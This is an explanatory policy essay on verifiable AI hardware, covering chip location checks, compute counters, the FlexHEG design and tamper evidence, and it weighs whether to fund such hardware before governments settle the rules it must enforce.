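# When to start building verifiable AI hardware: deciding on long engineering work before the rules are known

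## What verifiable AI hardware is and why its timing is disputed

Verifiable AI hardware is equipment in or beside AI chips that lets the chips' owner prove specified facts about them to an outsider, such as a regulator, a chip exporter or a foreign government. AI chips, also called accelerators or GPUs, are processors made for training or running AI models, usually in data centres. Verification here means giving one party good reason to believe that another is following a rule, without relying on trust.

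Chips on sale today contain some of the necessary parts. The more ambitious designs have mostly not been built and would take years to develop, test and install. Governments have not settled which rules the hardware would have to support, so anyone with money or engineers to commit has to decide whether to start before the rules are known, do part of the work, or wait.

### Why rules might run through chips

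Training a large AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send anywhere, but a chip can be in only one place and serve one owner at a time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that few companies make AI chips. Nvidia leads in design and TSMC in fabrication, and ASML is among the handful of companies that supply the chipmaking machines. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule that applied only to them would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

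Some laws already regulate AI models by how much computing went into training them. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain depend on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them. Being unable to check matters more between rival states. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, starts from the case in which world leaders agree to halt or limit AI development. Each leader would then want to know where the other countries' chips are, how they are used, and what the resulting models can do.

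Verifiable AI hardware gives evidence only about the chips that carry it or connect to it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal to gather evidence of computing from the data entering and leaving a group of connected chips, explicitly excludes undeclared chips. Finding a hidden data centre requires other methods, such as sales records, inspections and espionage.

### Four things the hardware might prove or enforce

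Location is the easiest example to picture. A data centre in Malaysia that bought American chips might show that the chips are still in Malaysia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the smuggling this would catch, in which a shell company imports chips legally into a third country, relabels them and ships them on to China.

A rule might instead concern the workload, the job the chips are running. A company that had promised not to train a new large model could show that it spent the month using its chips to answer customers' questions. Software can already make rough distinctions between workloads. Ansari reports classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. That figure comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators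 who disguise their work.

A developer might also show how much computing it did, for example that a training run stayed below 10^25 operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has internal counters that track operations. But engineers designed those counters for debugging, and they can be manipulated through the chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs the device. Ansari says that making the count believable to a distrustful outsider still needs research and development.

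An operating licence provides enforcement as well as proof. The chip works at full capacity only while it holds a valid digital key, which might cover a fixed number of operations. When the key runs out, the chip stops or slows until the issuer supplies another. A regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a stolen chip. Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock functions of Intel chips, is a commercial precedent.

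### How an outsider can believe what a chip reports

Most of these schemes depend on remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity or the software it runs, and a verifier elsewhere checks the signature. The chip signs with a secret number, its private key, and the verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. The check shows which chip produced the statement and whether anyone altered it on the way. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that Google already uses on-chip mechanisms to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

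An operator who controls the software could feed a false total into the signing process, and the signature would still be valid. Designers therefore want the measuring and signing to happen inside a trusted execution environment, which is a protected part of a processor. The machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents and results unnoticed. A program there could count operations and release only the total, which would also keep the owner's model and data private.

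Commercial chip security mostly guards an owner against outsiders. In verification the owner is the suspect, and has the chip on a bench with all the time in the world. Engineers have two broad answers to this:

- Tamper-evident hardware is built so that interference leaves marks an inspector can find. Somebody has to come and look.
- Tamper-proof hardware is built to withstand interference even when no inspector visits. This is a goal, since no device is perfectly so.

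Which standard a programme needs depends on whom it must stop. The risk of a broken seal being discovered may deter a company that fears exposure, but it will not deter a government that has decided to break an agreement openly. Ansari argues for the tamper-evident standard, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear material. That seems right for showing what a chip has done so far, provided inspectors get access. It is not enough to guarantee how the chip will be used in future, because the owner could remove the mechanism the day after the last inspection and keep computing.

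### A location check, step by step

Suppose an exporter has sold chips to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and a regulator wants evidence that the chips are not in China. The regulator has a trusted computer, called a landmark server, in Singapore, about 300 km from the data centre.

1. The server sends the chip a challenge, an unpredictable number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
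3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. The server turns the delay into a maximum distance.

The last step needs only one physical constant. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A draft from the IETF (2026), the body that writes technical standards for the internet, gives the same speed. The signal must go out and come back, so if *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds and *d* the distance in kilometres:

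2*d* ≤ 200*t*, and so *d* ≤ 100*t*

A reply after 10 ms puts the chip at most 1,000 km from Singapore. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km away, so the chip is not there. It might still be in Sumatra rather than Kuala Lumpur, but the regulator could narrow down the location with more servers, each of which would limit the chip to a different circle on the map.

The result is an upper limit because ordinary delays can only make a chip look further away than it is. Internet traffic takes detours, and IAPS traced a route from Moscow to New York that ran 11,050 km, against about 7,500 km in a straight line. Congestion and the time the chip needs to sign add more delay. An owner who deliberately slows the replies therefore only weakens his own proof. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume the worst about any chip whose replies don't rule out a forbidden place.

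Speeding up the reply is the more useful trick for a smuggler. Radio signals travel at about 300,000 km per second, 50% faster than light in fibre. If a regulator adopts that speed as the limit, no signal can beat the bound, but the 10 ms circle grows to 1,500 km. IAPS's trials with real delays suggest that nearby chips would then often fail to prove they are nearby, perhaps more than half the time. Some verifiers would instead shrink the circle by allowing for normal congestion, but an owner could then make his chips appear closer than they are by renting a private, uncongested cable.

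The location check also depends on the private key staying in the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key, and another device could then answer from an approved address. They propose recognising each chip by its physical quirks instead, and report up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

Satellite positioning could also locate chips, but its signals may not reach them inside a data centre, and researchers have faked the signals with about $200 of equipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that the delay method works only once the chips are installed and networked, so it misses a diversion during shipping. The paper reports a rudimentary working prototype on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. The method is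 imprecise near borders. Kaliningrad, in Russia, is about 100 km from Gdańsk, in Poland, which changes the round trip by only one millisecond.

### Three ways to supply the hardware

*Part II* of a three-part report on a design called FlexHEG (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares ways of getting such functions into data centres.

Updating the firmware on existing chips is the fastest of the three options. Many chips accept only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature, which makes it harder to replace than ordinary software. An update could, for instance, make a chip require periodic authorisation to keep running. But an update doesn't change the chip's physical protection, and outside auditors may struggle to confirm what the code does on a proprietary design.

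A retrofit is verification equipment added to chips or servers that already exist. Engineers might plug a monitoring device into a spare slot in the server, or replace its network card with one that also checks the traffic. A retrofit needs less help from the chip's designer than a built-in mechanism does, and it can be added to equipment bought years earlier. But an attacker can separate an added part from the chip more easily than a built-in one, so the chip and the added part may need a protective enclosure around them.

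New chip designs offer the best security and the fullest access to what the chip is doing, because the monitoring circuits can be on the same piece of silicon as the circuits they monitor. They require the manufacturer's close cooperation and probably years of preparation, and they can't add monitoring circuits to AI chips already in use.

### FlexHEG, the most ambitious proposal

FlexHEG stands for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, written for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. The design has two main parts. A "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and everything else and can read all the data and instructions going in and out. A secure enclosure surrounds the processor, the AI chip and the chip's memory. If sensors detect an attempt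 to break in, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also blow microscopic fuses in the AI chip to disable it permanently.

To verify a limit on training, each guarantee processor would record the operations on its own chip and exchange signed records with the others in the data centre. Together they could certify that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact figure or how the developer trained it. With different settings, the same device could stop the training at the limit.

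The device would be flexible because owners and governments could change what it checks by installing new firmware. It could require signatures from several states before accepting a new rule, and it could block a chip whose owner missed a required update, which might be due every three months. The designers want the whole device to be open to inspection, so that no country has to fear a hidden back door in another's product.

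Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and the complexity of the rules. They suggest starting with existing security features, simple seals and sensors, and an adapted network card. Updates cannot fix every problem, since a search for weaknesses in a computer system may look the same to the guarantee processor whether the user means to repair or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that simpler methods might make FlexHEG unnecessary if the main states trusted each other enough.

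### The dispute over timing

The case for starting early rests on lead time, which runs from the decision to start until enough working hardware is installed to rely on. Petrie and colleagues say that development should ideally begin "as soon as possible", and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without verification features grows while development is delayed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from an Oxford research group, adds that investment today can shape which agreements become politically possible.

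People who favor waiting worry that the finished hardware may be unable to check the rule that is eventually adopted. O'Gara and colleagues accept that researchers cannot foresee every use of these mechanisms, and *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware. Demand may also fade. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told Transformer that location checks make sense only while Washington cares about restricting China's access to chips, which it may not do for much longer.

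## The argument for starting before the rules are known

The case for an early start has four premises. They come from different authors, and some have much better support than others.

1. Some of the work takes serial time, the part of the lead time that more money or staff cannot shorten because each step needs the one before. A government that starts in a crisis cannot buy those years back.
2. Being late would cost far more than the research.
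3. Working verification makes an agreement more likely, so if everyone waits for an agreement before building the hardware, neither may arrive.
4. The countries that could require the hardware today may lose that power as chipmaking spreads.

The argument depends on the claim about serial time. If a large enough budget could produce the hardware in a few months, a government could wait until the rules were known and then order what it needed.

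### Steps that money cannot hurry

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) separates verification methods that governments could put in place quickly, if they had the political will, from six that need work well beforehand.

FlexHEG is on the list because engineers must design, build and test the secure processor before anyone can install it. A version built into the AI chip also has to fit the chipmaker's release schedule. Nvidia releases a new data-centre design about every one to two years, according to forecaster Alvin Ånestrand's post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* (Forecasting AI Futures). A feature that misses one design therefore has to wait for the next.

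Scher and Thiergart also want chips that can run finished models but are impractical for training new ones. An agreement could then restrict training without restricting everyday use. The chips would have to remain impractical for training even after researchers invented new training methods, and that may be impossible. They would also have to make up a large share of all AI chips before an agreement could depend on them.

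Another item is a data centre that two rival governments trust, where a verifier could re-run part of a developer's declared work to check the declaration. Constructing the building is easier than establishing that trust, because each government would need confidence that nobody in the supply chain, including Nvidia, TSMC and the memory maker Micron, had planted a weakness in the machines. Gaining that confidence might take years of joint work.

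The rest of the list needs no new chips. Governments should track the AI chips already sold, track the supply chain so that nobody can make chips in secret, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. This work is urgent largely because the opportunities to do it disappear. Scher and Thiergart wanted close tracking of H100 resales throughout 2025, and any sale left unrecorded then is hard to reconstruct now. Stolen weights can run on machines that no inspector knows about. This half of the list supports an early start on something other than verifiable hardware, so a funder shouldn't count it as support for chip design.

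Arms control history suggests that a hurried programme can achieve more than the argument for starting early assumes. The INF Treaty of 1987, between the United States and the Soviet Union, eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles and let inspectors visit sites. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), written for the US Congress, records that American agencies had sponsored little outside research on on-site monitoring before the talks, because decades of Soviet refusals had made inspections look hopeless. Sandia National Laboratories began studying how to monitor the perimeter and gates of a site in late 1983, but did not focus on a particular design until late 1986. Officials then gave Sandia three months to build a full-scale demonstration. After the treaty was signed, Sandia led a 12-month effort that produced a neutron detector to distinguish a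 banned missile with three warheads from a permitted missile with one.

The Office of Technology Assessment gives part of the credit to modest earlier spending on long-term research and to the technology the laboratories already had. That supports keeping a capable team at work, which costs much less than finishing a product for an unknown rule. The comparison is limited because the treaty's inspectors needed equipment for particular sites, while AI hardware would have to be installed in most large data centres. One delay also had little to do with budgets, since the Soviet Union had to approve the detector and the two sides took two years after the signing to formalise the inspection procedures. Early American research could not have removed that step, though early joint research with the Soviet Union might have shortened it.

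Scher and Thiergart themselves think governments could verify many agreements even if the need came very soon, provided inspectors got enough access. Inspectors can count chips and set up cameras without waiting for a new processor. The serial-time claim is therefore strong for the ambitious hardware but much weaker for verification as a whole.

### What being late would cost

An early memo on the FlexHEG design, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can give assurance that no credible attempt to break them would succeed. On that view, building the hardware too late would allow whatever harm the rules would have prevented, which in a catastrophe would be enormous.

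The loss from delay is probably less than the hardware's full value in most cases, because a government without the hardware could still insist on inspections or use a blunter rule. Export controls are one such rule. According to CNAS, American controls on chip sales have to be far-reaching to be effective, which harms US chip firms and may alienate partner countries, whereas checks on the chips themselves would permit narrower controls. The loss is therefore the difference in value between the hardware and its best substitute, which may be small when a regulator is dealing with a company in its own jurisdiction but could be very large when a rival state won't admit inspectors to its military data centres.

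The research looks cheap compared with being late. FlexHEG projects received about $4 million from two funders in November 2024, according to Forecasting AI Futures. A serious government programme could cost much more. The US Department of Energy spent about $130 million on arms control verification technology in 1990 alone, more than half of it on monitoring nuclear tests. But manufacturing the hardware and fitting it to the world's AI chips would cost far more than designing it. Because the premise compares lateness only with research, it can justify prototypes and tests but doesn't by itself justify an order to put the hardware in every chip.

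### Whether verification makes agreements likelier

Two rivals may both prefer a deal and still not sign it, because neither can tell whether the other would keep it. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, call this the assurance dilemma. They give the example of US vice president JD Vance, who was asked in an interview whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. Ammann also co-authored the FlexHEG reports, so she has a stake in the proposed remedy. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar argument about operating licences. They argue that the ability to enforce a rule makes countries more confident that others are complying, which gives them more reason to cooperate.

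The Office of Technology Assessment describes how, before treaty talks, American planners worked out which limits would serve the country and how to verify them. They might drop a limit that they could not verify acceptably, so the lack of a technique could rule out an option before the other side had heard of it. New monitoring methods could restore such options.

It is harder to say how often this has happened. Scher and Thiergart write that effective verification has been a catalyst for agreements before, citing Toivanen's *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies* (2017), a case study of the INF Treaty. Toivanen finds that the treaty's verification approaches existed before verification came up in the negotiations, so they were available once politics had shifted. The preparation had an important effect, but "only after a period of latency". In this account,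 the technology let negotiators take advantage of a political change, so the case is weaker evidence that technology can produce such a change.

Toivanen's account also does not fit well with the Office of Technology Assessment's, in which the laboratories developed the systems while the talks proceeded. The disagreement may be partly about dates. The talks began in 1980 and broke off in 1983, so the work Sandia began in late 1983 came after the talks had started but could still have come before serious discussion of inspections.

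Ånestrand has put numbers on the effect for AI. He starts from a 19% chance of a US-China treaty on AI by 2030, the figure from the forecasting site Metaculus. He guesses that the chance would rise to about 30% if tamper-evident hardware were available by 2029. His own estimate of the starting figure is 18%, which he builds from the arrival of AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability:

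(10% × 60%) + (30% × 40%) = 18%

He thinks AGI is 60% likely to arrive by 2030. He gives a treaty a 10% chance if it does and a 30% chance if it does not. He says the forecasts are largely intuition, and much of the probability is for non-binding agreements.

A funder who built the hardware without a significant governance initiative should expect it to add less than the full eleven points between 19% and 30%. Governments that are already serious about an agreement are more likely to pay for verification, so the hardware would tend to appear in futures where a treaty was likely anyway. Consistent with this, Ånestrand puts the chance of tamper-evident or tamper-proof hardware being on sale by 2030 at about 70% if there is a significant governance initiative and 15% if there is none. He also allows that a treaty could come first and commit its parties to developing the hardware together.

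### Shrinking leverage over chip production

A few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips. CNAS points out that only those countries would have to coordinate to get a feature into every such chip. Ansari argues that this control is temporary. As of 2023, only Samsung and Intel competed with TSMC in the most advanced manufacturing, but China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. An American mandate would not bind a Chinese chipmaker selling Chinese designs.

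Ansari expects the window to close by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones, and compares these dates with a development time of six to eight years or more for the most critical mechanisms. A programme that began in 2026 would then finish in 2032 at the earliest, which leaves no margin if the pessimistic date is right. The development times come from CNAS, so the two reports are not independent evidence of urgency.

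The closing dates are scenarios, and the experts whom Ansari cites disagree about how advanced China's chipmaking is. One describes it as generations behind in key areas, another reports that domestic chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs, and a third thinks self-sufficiency is years if not decades away. Using the leverage may also reduce it. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up the rival's own innovation.

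Ansari adds two trends unrelated to who makes the chips: developers need less computing for a given result, and they can increasingly spread training over many sites. In Scher and Thiergart's illustration of the first trend, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later if efficiency tripled each year. These trends make the hardware less effective as well as harder to require. If small groups of older chips become enough for dangerous work, a mechanism that reaches new chips in 2034 will cover less of the problem, even if every government has ordered it. The trends favour hurrying only if the hardware can still arrive in time to be useful. Otherwise, they favour spending the money on something else.

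### Installing a feature before using it

Aarne, Fist and Withers separate the decision to install from the decision to use in their CNAS report. Governments could require the security features in the most powerful chips, leave them idle for years, and still respond quickly to a new threat. This partly answers the complaint that nobody knows the rules yet, since governments could install a general capability now and choose the rule later.

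But a requirement to install the hardware is also a rule, and governments would have to adopt it before they could say exactly what it was for. Buyers would have to accept an inactive control inside their chips, trusting a promise about how it would later be used. CNAS suggests winning over chip firms by promising them future access to export markets if they build the features, but that may do little to reassure foreign customers. Ansari is more cautious about mandates, arguing that governments should fund the research but not pass laws that assume mechanisms that don't yet exist.

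### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, offer a general defence of preparing without knowing the rules. They make four assumptions:

- AI may, within ten years, bring a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or which policies would handle them best.
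- A technology with such military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- The institutions for that oversight take years to build.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid overregulating for now and build up their ability to regulate competently later. They oppose leaving everything to the market because governments will eventually step in, and an unprepared government may regulate harshly or badly. They also oppose writing detailed rules in advance because governments have been poor at predicting technology. Their example is a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They recommend reporting duties for AI developers, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security for model weights, and hiring more experts than current rules require.

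The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would have governments spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital on keeping options open, and worry only about harm to innovation. They write that a measure with a 95% chance of wasting its money and a 5% chance of some positive impact would still justify its cost a thousand times over in expectation.

Winter and Bullock's essay is about government capacity, as is the shorter version by Bullock (2026), so applying it to verifiable hardware is an extension. Part of the reasoning applies well, because hardware also takes years to prepare and some of it could serve several different rules. But a government can move an expert to a new problem next week, while a finished chip can be repurposed only if its design allows it. Winter and Bullock mention a 2024 California bill that would have covered only models costing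 more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. A firmware update could adapt a device to a new threshold, but not to a rule that required a measurement the device had no circuit to make.

Winter and Bullock also answer the objection that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that elected officials should supervise the regulators, and that reporting duties and expert staff are hard to abuse. They deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list. An operating licence that can stop a chip looks more like an emergency power than a reporting duty, so their reply doesn't cover the more forceful kinds of verifiable hardware.

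### Where the 95% argument fails

Suppose a measure costs *C* and has a 5% chance of producing a benefit *B*. It pays on average if

0.05*B* > *C*, and so *B* > 20*C*

A $100 million programme would need a possible benefit of more than $2 billion to be worth its cost. To be worth a thousand times its cost, it would need a possible benefit of $2 trillion, which is not absurd for something that might improve the outcome of a second industrial revolution.

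This calculation assumes that in the other 95% of cases the money is lost and nothing else changes. If the programme also has a 6% chance of doing damage as large as the hoped-for benefit, it is a bad bet even if it costs nothing, because the high stakes that made the price look trivial apply to the damage too. Winter and Bullock allow for this by limiting their argument to realistic measures that seem "likely to have net-positive results" and warning against counterproductive ones. Anyone who applies their 95% figure to hardware also has to show that a control inside other people's chips meets this condition.

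The calculation also compares the programme only with doing nothing. A convinced government may have almost unlimited money, but few engineers can secure a chip against a hostile state. If those engineers could work on a project with a 10% chance of the same benefit, assigning them to this programme, with its 5% chance, is a loss even though it passes the test above. Officials' attention is also limited, and a year spent arguing for a chip mandate might instead have gone into tracking the chips already sold, which Scher and Thiergart also consider urgent.

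Finally, the inequality doesn't account for when the project starts. A project with a 5% chance of success today might have a 20% chance in two years, once a draft rule shows what the hardware must measure. Waiting would then be better unless the delay did enough harm to outweigh the improved odds. The 95% argument alone doesn't show whether to wait, so the case for starting now still depends on how much of the work takes serial time.

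## How early work can be wasted or do harm

Long serial time is a reason to start work early only if the work will turn out to be useful. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) argues that distant problems are hard to see clearly, so a given amount of work on them is usually worth more when done later. He imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, and who may then learn that AI was not the greatest threat to humanity's survival, that she had picked the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord doesn't blame her for failing to foresee this, but thinks she took more risk than she needed to. He finds it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

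He exempts course setting, self-improvement and growth, because their benefits build up over time. Course setting means checking whether an effort is going in the wrong direction and correcting it if so. Self-improvement gives a person or organisation a lasting gain in ability, and growth increases the labour available later, for example by recruiting people. In verifiable hardware, studying which measurements different rules would need is course setting, and training security engineers is growth. A prototype can also be exempt if it is built to learn which parts of the problem are hard.

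Serial depth, Ord's term for work that has to go through many stages in order, also favours an early start. Ord is least certain of this factor, because the business examples he knows of last a couple of years at most. This uncertainty is a problem for the argument in the last section, which depends on serial time. But the book he cites, *The Mythical Man-Month*, is about software, and chips take longer to make.

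Ord wrote in 2014, when surveyed experts expected roughly human-level AI around 2040. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay, he gives 2038 as his median date for AI that transforms the world. He now warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't clear until the events arrive. He also advises less enthusiasm for approaches tailored to today's world. Near-sightedness should therefore be a weaker objection to early work than it was in 2014, but it is still a strong objection to a device designed around one current rule.

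### Misfit: measuring the wrong thing

In October 2023 an American executive order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ansari recounts that a new order revoked it in January 2025. Engineers who had started building a device to count operations for that rule would have lost their reason to build it after 15 months, probably before they had anything to install.

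The investment is in much more danger if regulators apply the rule to a different activity than if they only change the threshold, because a firmware update could set a new threshold. Regulators may well need to change the threshold. Ansari points out that the EU's is fixed, while the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months.

Hardware built early to measure training could be wasted if the rules end up covering deployment, meaning the use of a finished model. Scher and Thiergart call training computation a highly imperfect proxy for danger. If a dangerous model is already widely available, the harm comes from running it, and small models run on laptops. A counter could show how many operations a chip had performed that day, but not whether the model was being used for homework or a cyberattack.

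Training may also spread across more data centres. Scher and Thiergart describe splitting a run that needs 100,000 H100s across 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. Even if the split raised the cost by 30%, a state determined to break an agreement could afford it. Counters would still work on each chip, but governments that had fitted them only in the largest data centres would miss all 20 sites. Even if they had fitted them everywhere, they would still need a way to show that 20 apparently separate jobs were parts of one run.

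Location checks can also fail to fit the rules. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip passes the location check in both cases. Washington has already moved towards regulating who uses a chip as well as where it is. The Commerce Department has new rules on remote access to chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A location tool cannot check who is using a chip from another country.

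The best way to avoid wasted work is to develop parts that many possible rules would need. O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to produce a set of tools that governments can later choose whether to use, and they value flexible mechanisms most. Scher and Thiergart's method for checking a limit on training begins by locating the chips, so a good way to locate them would help enforce both export controls and training limits. Nearly every scheme also needs a secure place to store the chip's private key.

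This reply holds for the shared parts but hardly applies to a specialised counter. A device flexible enough to check many different rules must also have access to more of what the chip is doing, which makes it more attractive to intruders and more worrying to the chip's owner.

### Obsolescence: when chips and networks change

Hardware that suits the rule can still fail because the machines around it have changed. One method that Scher and Thiergart consider promising caps the data entering and leaving a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips exchange data with one another at full speed, but their connection to the outside is very slow. It can carry a model's written answers, but not the much larger flow of updates that groups of chips exchange when they train a model together.

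The cap depends on how training works today. Researchers have already found ways for distant groups of chips to exchange updates less often. Each such improvement allows more training over the same slow connection, so the cap could stop separating permitted from forbidden work even if no one tampers with it.

Physical designs also become outdated. A secure enclosure has to fit the server without disrupting its cooling, and some of the newest AI chips need liquid cooling. O'Gara and colleagues list the variety of chip designs and network layouts among the open problems. Even Nvidia has to deal with differences between generations of its own chips. It planned to start its location software with its Blackwell chips, which have better attestation features, and was still exploring support for the older Hopper and Ampere chips, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT World.

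A separate verification processor could outlast several generations of AI chips. Scher and Thiergart note that such a processor can be much slower than the chip it monitors, so engineers would not have to redesign it each time the chip got faster. This approach suits a processor that only signs statements or stores occasional records. FlexHEG's guarantee processor is a harder case because all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through it, and Ansari says the published research has not yet addressed how much that would reduce performance. A funder who fears obsolescence would therefore do better to pay for key storage, seals and methods of testing them than for the connections to one particular chip.

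### Cheaper later: letting better tools do the engineering

Another way to waste early effort, which Ord mentions, is to do by hand what later tools would make easy. AI systems might soon lay out circuits, write firmware and search designs for mistakes. Forecasting AI Futures also says that capable AI might greatly speed up the development of verification hardware. Neither source gives figures for chip engineering, so the size of the effect is a guess.

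Even so, the effect could be large enough to change the decision. Suppose a device needs two years of design followed by two years of manufacture and physical testing. A team that starts now finishes in four years. A team that waits two years for better tools, which cut the design work to six months, finishes only six months later. It also pays for much less design work and has two more years to learn about the likely rule before it starts designing.

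Better design tools will shorten the rest of the schedule less. The factory still has to make the chips, and testers still have to physically test samples of an enclosure to find out whether it resists attack. An AI system can suggest attacks and interpret the results, but if a sample fails, someone has to make a new one and attack it. In the example, even if tools made design instantaneous, the second team would only catch up with the first.

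The first team could also adopt the new tools when they arrived. Attackers would have them too, so a device might need longer testing before anyone can rely on it. The AI progress that speeds up the engineering may also make governments want the hardware sooner. The argument for waiting is therefore good for circuit layout and firmware, but weak for physical testing.

### Substitutes: sending inspectors

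Inspectors can collect much of the evidence that the hardware would supply. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access, such as visits to data centres, can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. Inspectors could verify location with the chip counts and cameras mentioned earlier.

Access could also help with checking workloads. An operator might let inspectors see the code while the chips did harmless work, so they could record the pattern of power use and network traffic. The inspectors could later compare new readings with that record without seeing sensitive data. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible and put the development time at under two years. They also recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, which can reveal what no device in a declared data centre could detect, such as a secret project elsewhere.

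A crude substitute may later make expensive verification hardware unnecessary. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord describes how the United States and the Soviet Union looked for a way to prove that they were getting rid of nuclear bombers. Eventually somebody suggested sawing the aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord argues that people find such solutions only after thinking about a problem for a long time. The story therefore supports thinking about verification early, but it is also a reason to hesitate before building expensive equipment.

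But access is what rival states are most likely to refuse, and Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will. Inspections also become harder as the number of sites grows. The training run on 100,000 chips would need inspectors at 20 data centres instead of one if the developer split it up.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would accept inspections, sworn statements from companies or location signals as proof of where chips are, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Infobae, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that the signals are the hardest of the three to evade and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, found them the cheapest. So technology can be cheaper and harder to evade than inspections, even where inspections are allowed. But these signals can use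 existing chips, so the finding does not show that a new secure processor would be worth its cost.

### Scarce engineers: the work they leave undone

A hardware programme would draw on people who know how to protect machines from a capable state, and other projects need the same people. One of these projects is securing model weights, which is already on Scher and Thiergart's list of early work and could take many years to achieve against the most capable states. Securing weights may be the only way to keep deployment open to monitoring, since an inspector can watch a model only while it stays in known data centres. An engineer who spends 2027 designing an enclosure for an unwritten treaty can't spend that time protecting weights that thieves may want today, and the programme's budget won't include that loss.

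Some work is useful for both verification and security. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between chips, which could help a verifier confirm which chips were working together and would also protect the weights and training data from theft. A funder could favour projects like this, or pay to train more engineers, a kind of growth that Ord exempts from his warning.

The size of the shortage is uncertain. The objection would be minor if other chip engineers could learn the work in a year, but serious if only a few hundred people in the world could do it, because funding would then mostly move them from one urgent job to another.

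### No buyer: hardware that nobody installs

A finished design is useless if chipmakers leave it out of their products. Few owners ask for chips designed to be secure against them. Forecasting AI Futures reports that there are no active FlexHEG projects and that progress appears to have stalled, because the work needs a lot of funding and may bring in little revenue. Banks, armed forces and AI companies might pay for protection against theft or tampering. But the post argues that chipmakers would probably have invested more already if that demand were strong. Some AI developers might also oppose hardware that made them easier to hold to account.

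Governments can create demand for this hardware, and in 2026 the politics changed quickly. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that he had nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on the account of one politician supporting his own bill.

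Nvidia's later conduct is better evidence. On 30 November it announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for reporting which chips they have and where. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News. The announcement came just before senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about how its chips had reached China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, but this one was not yet law.

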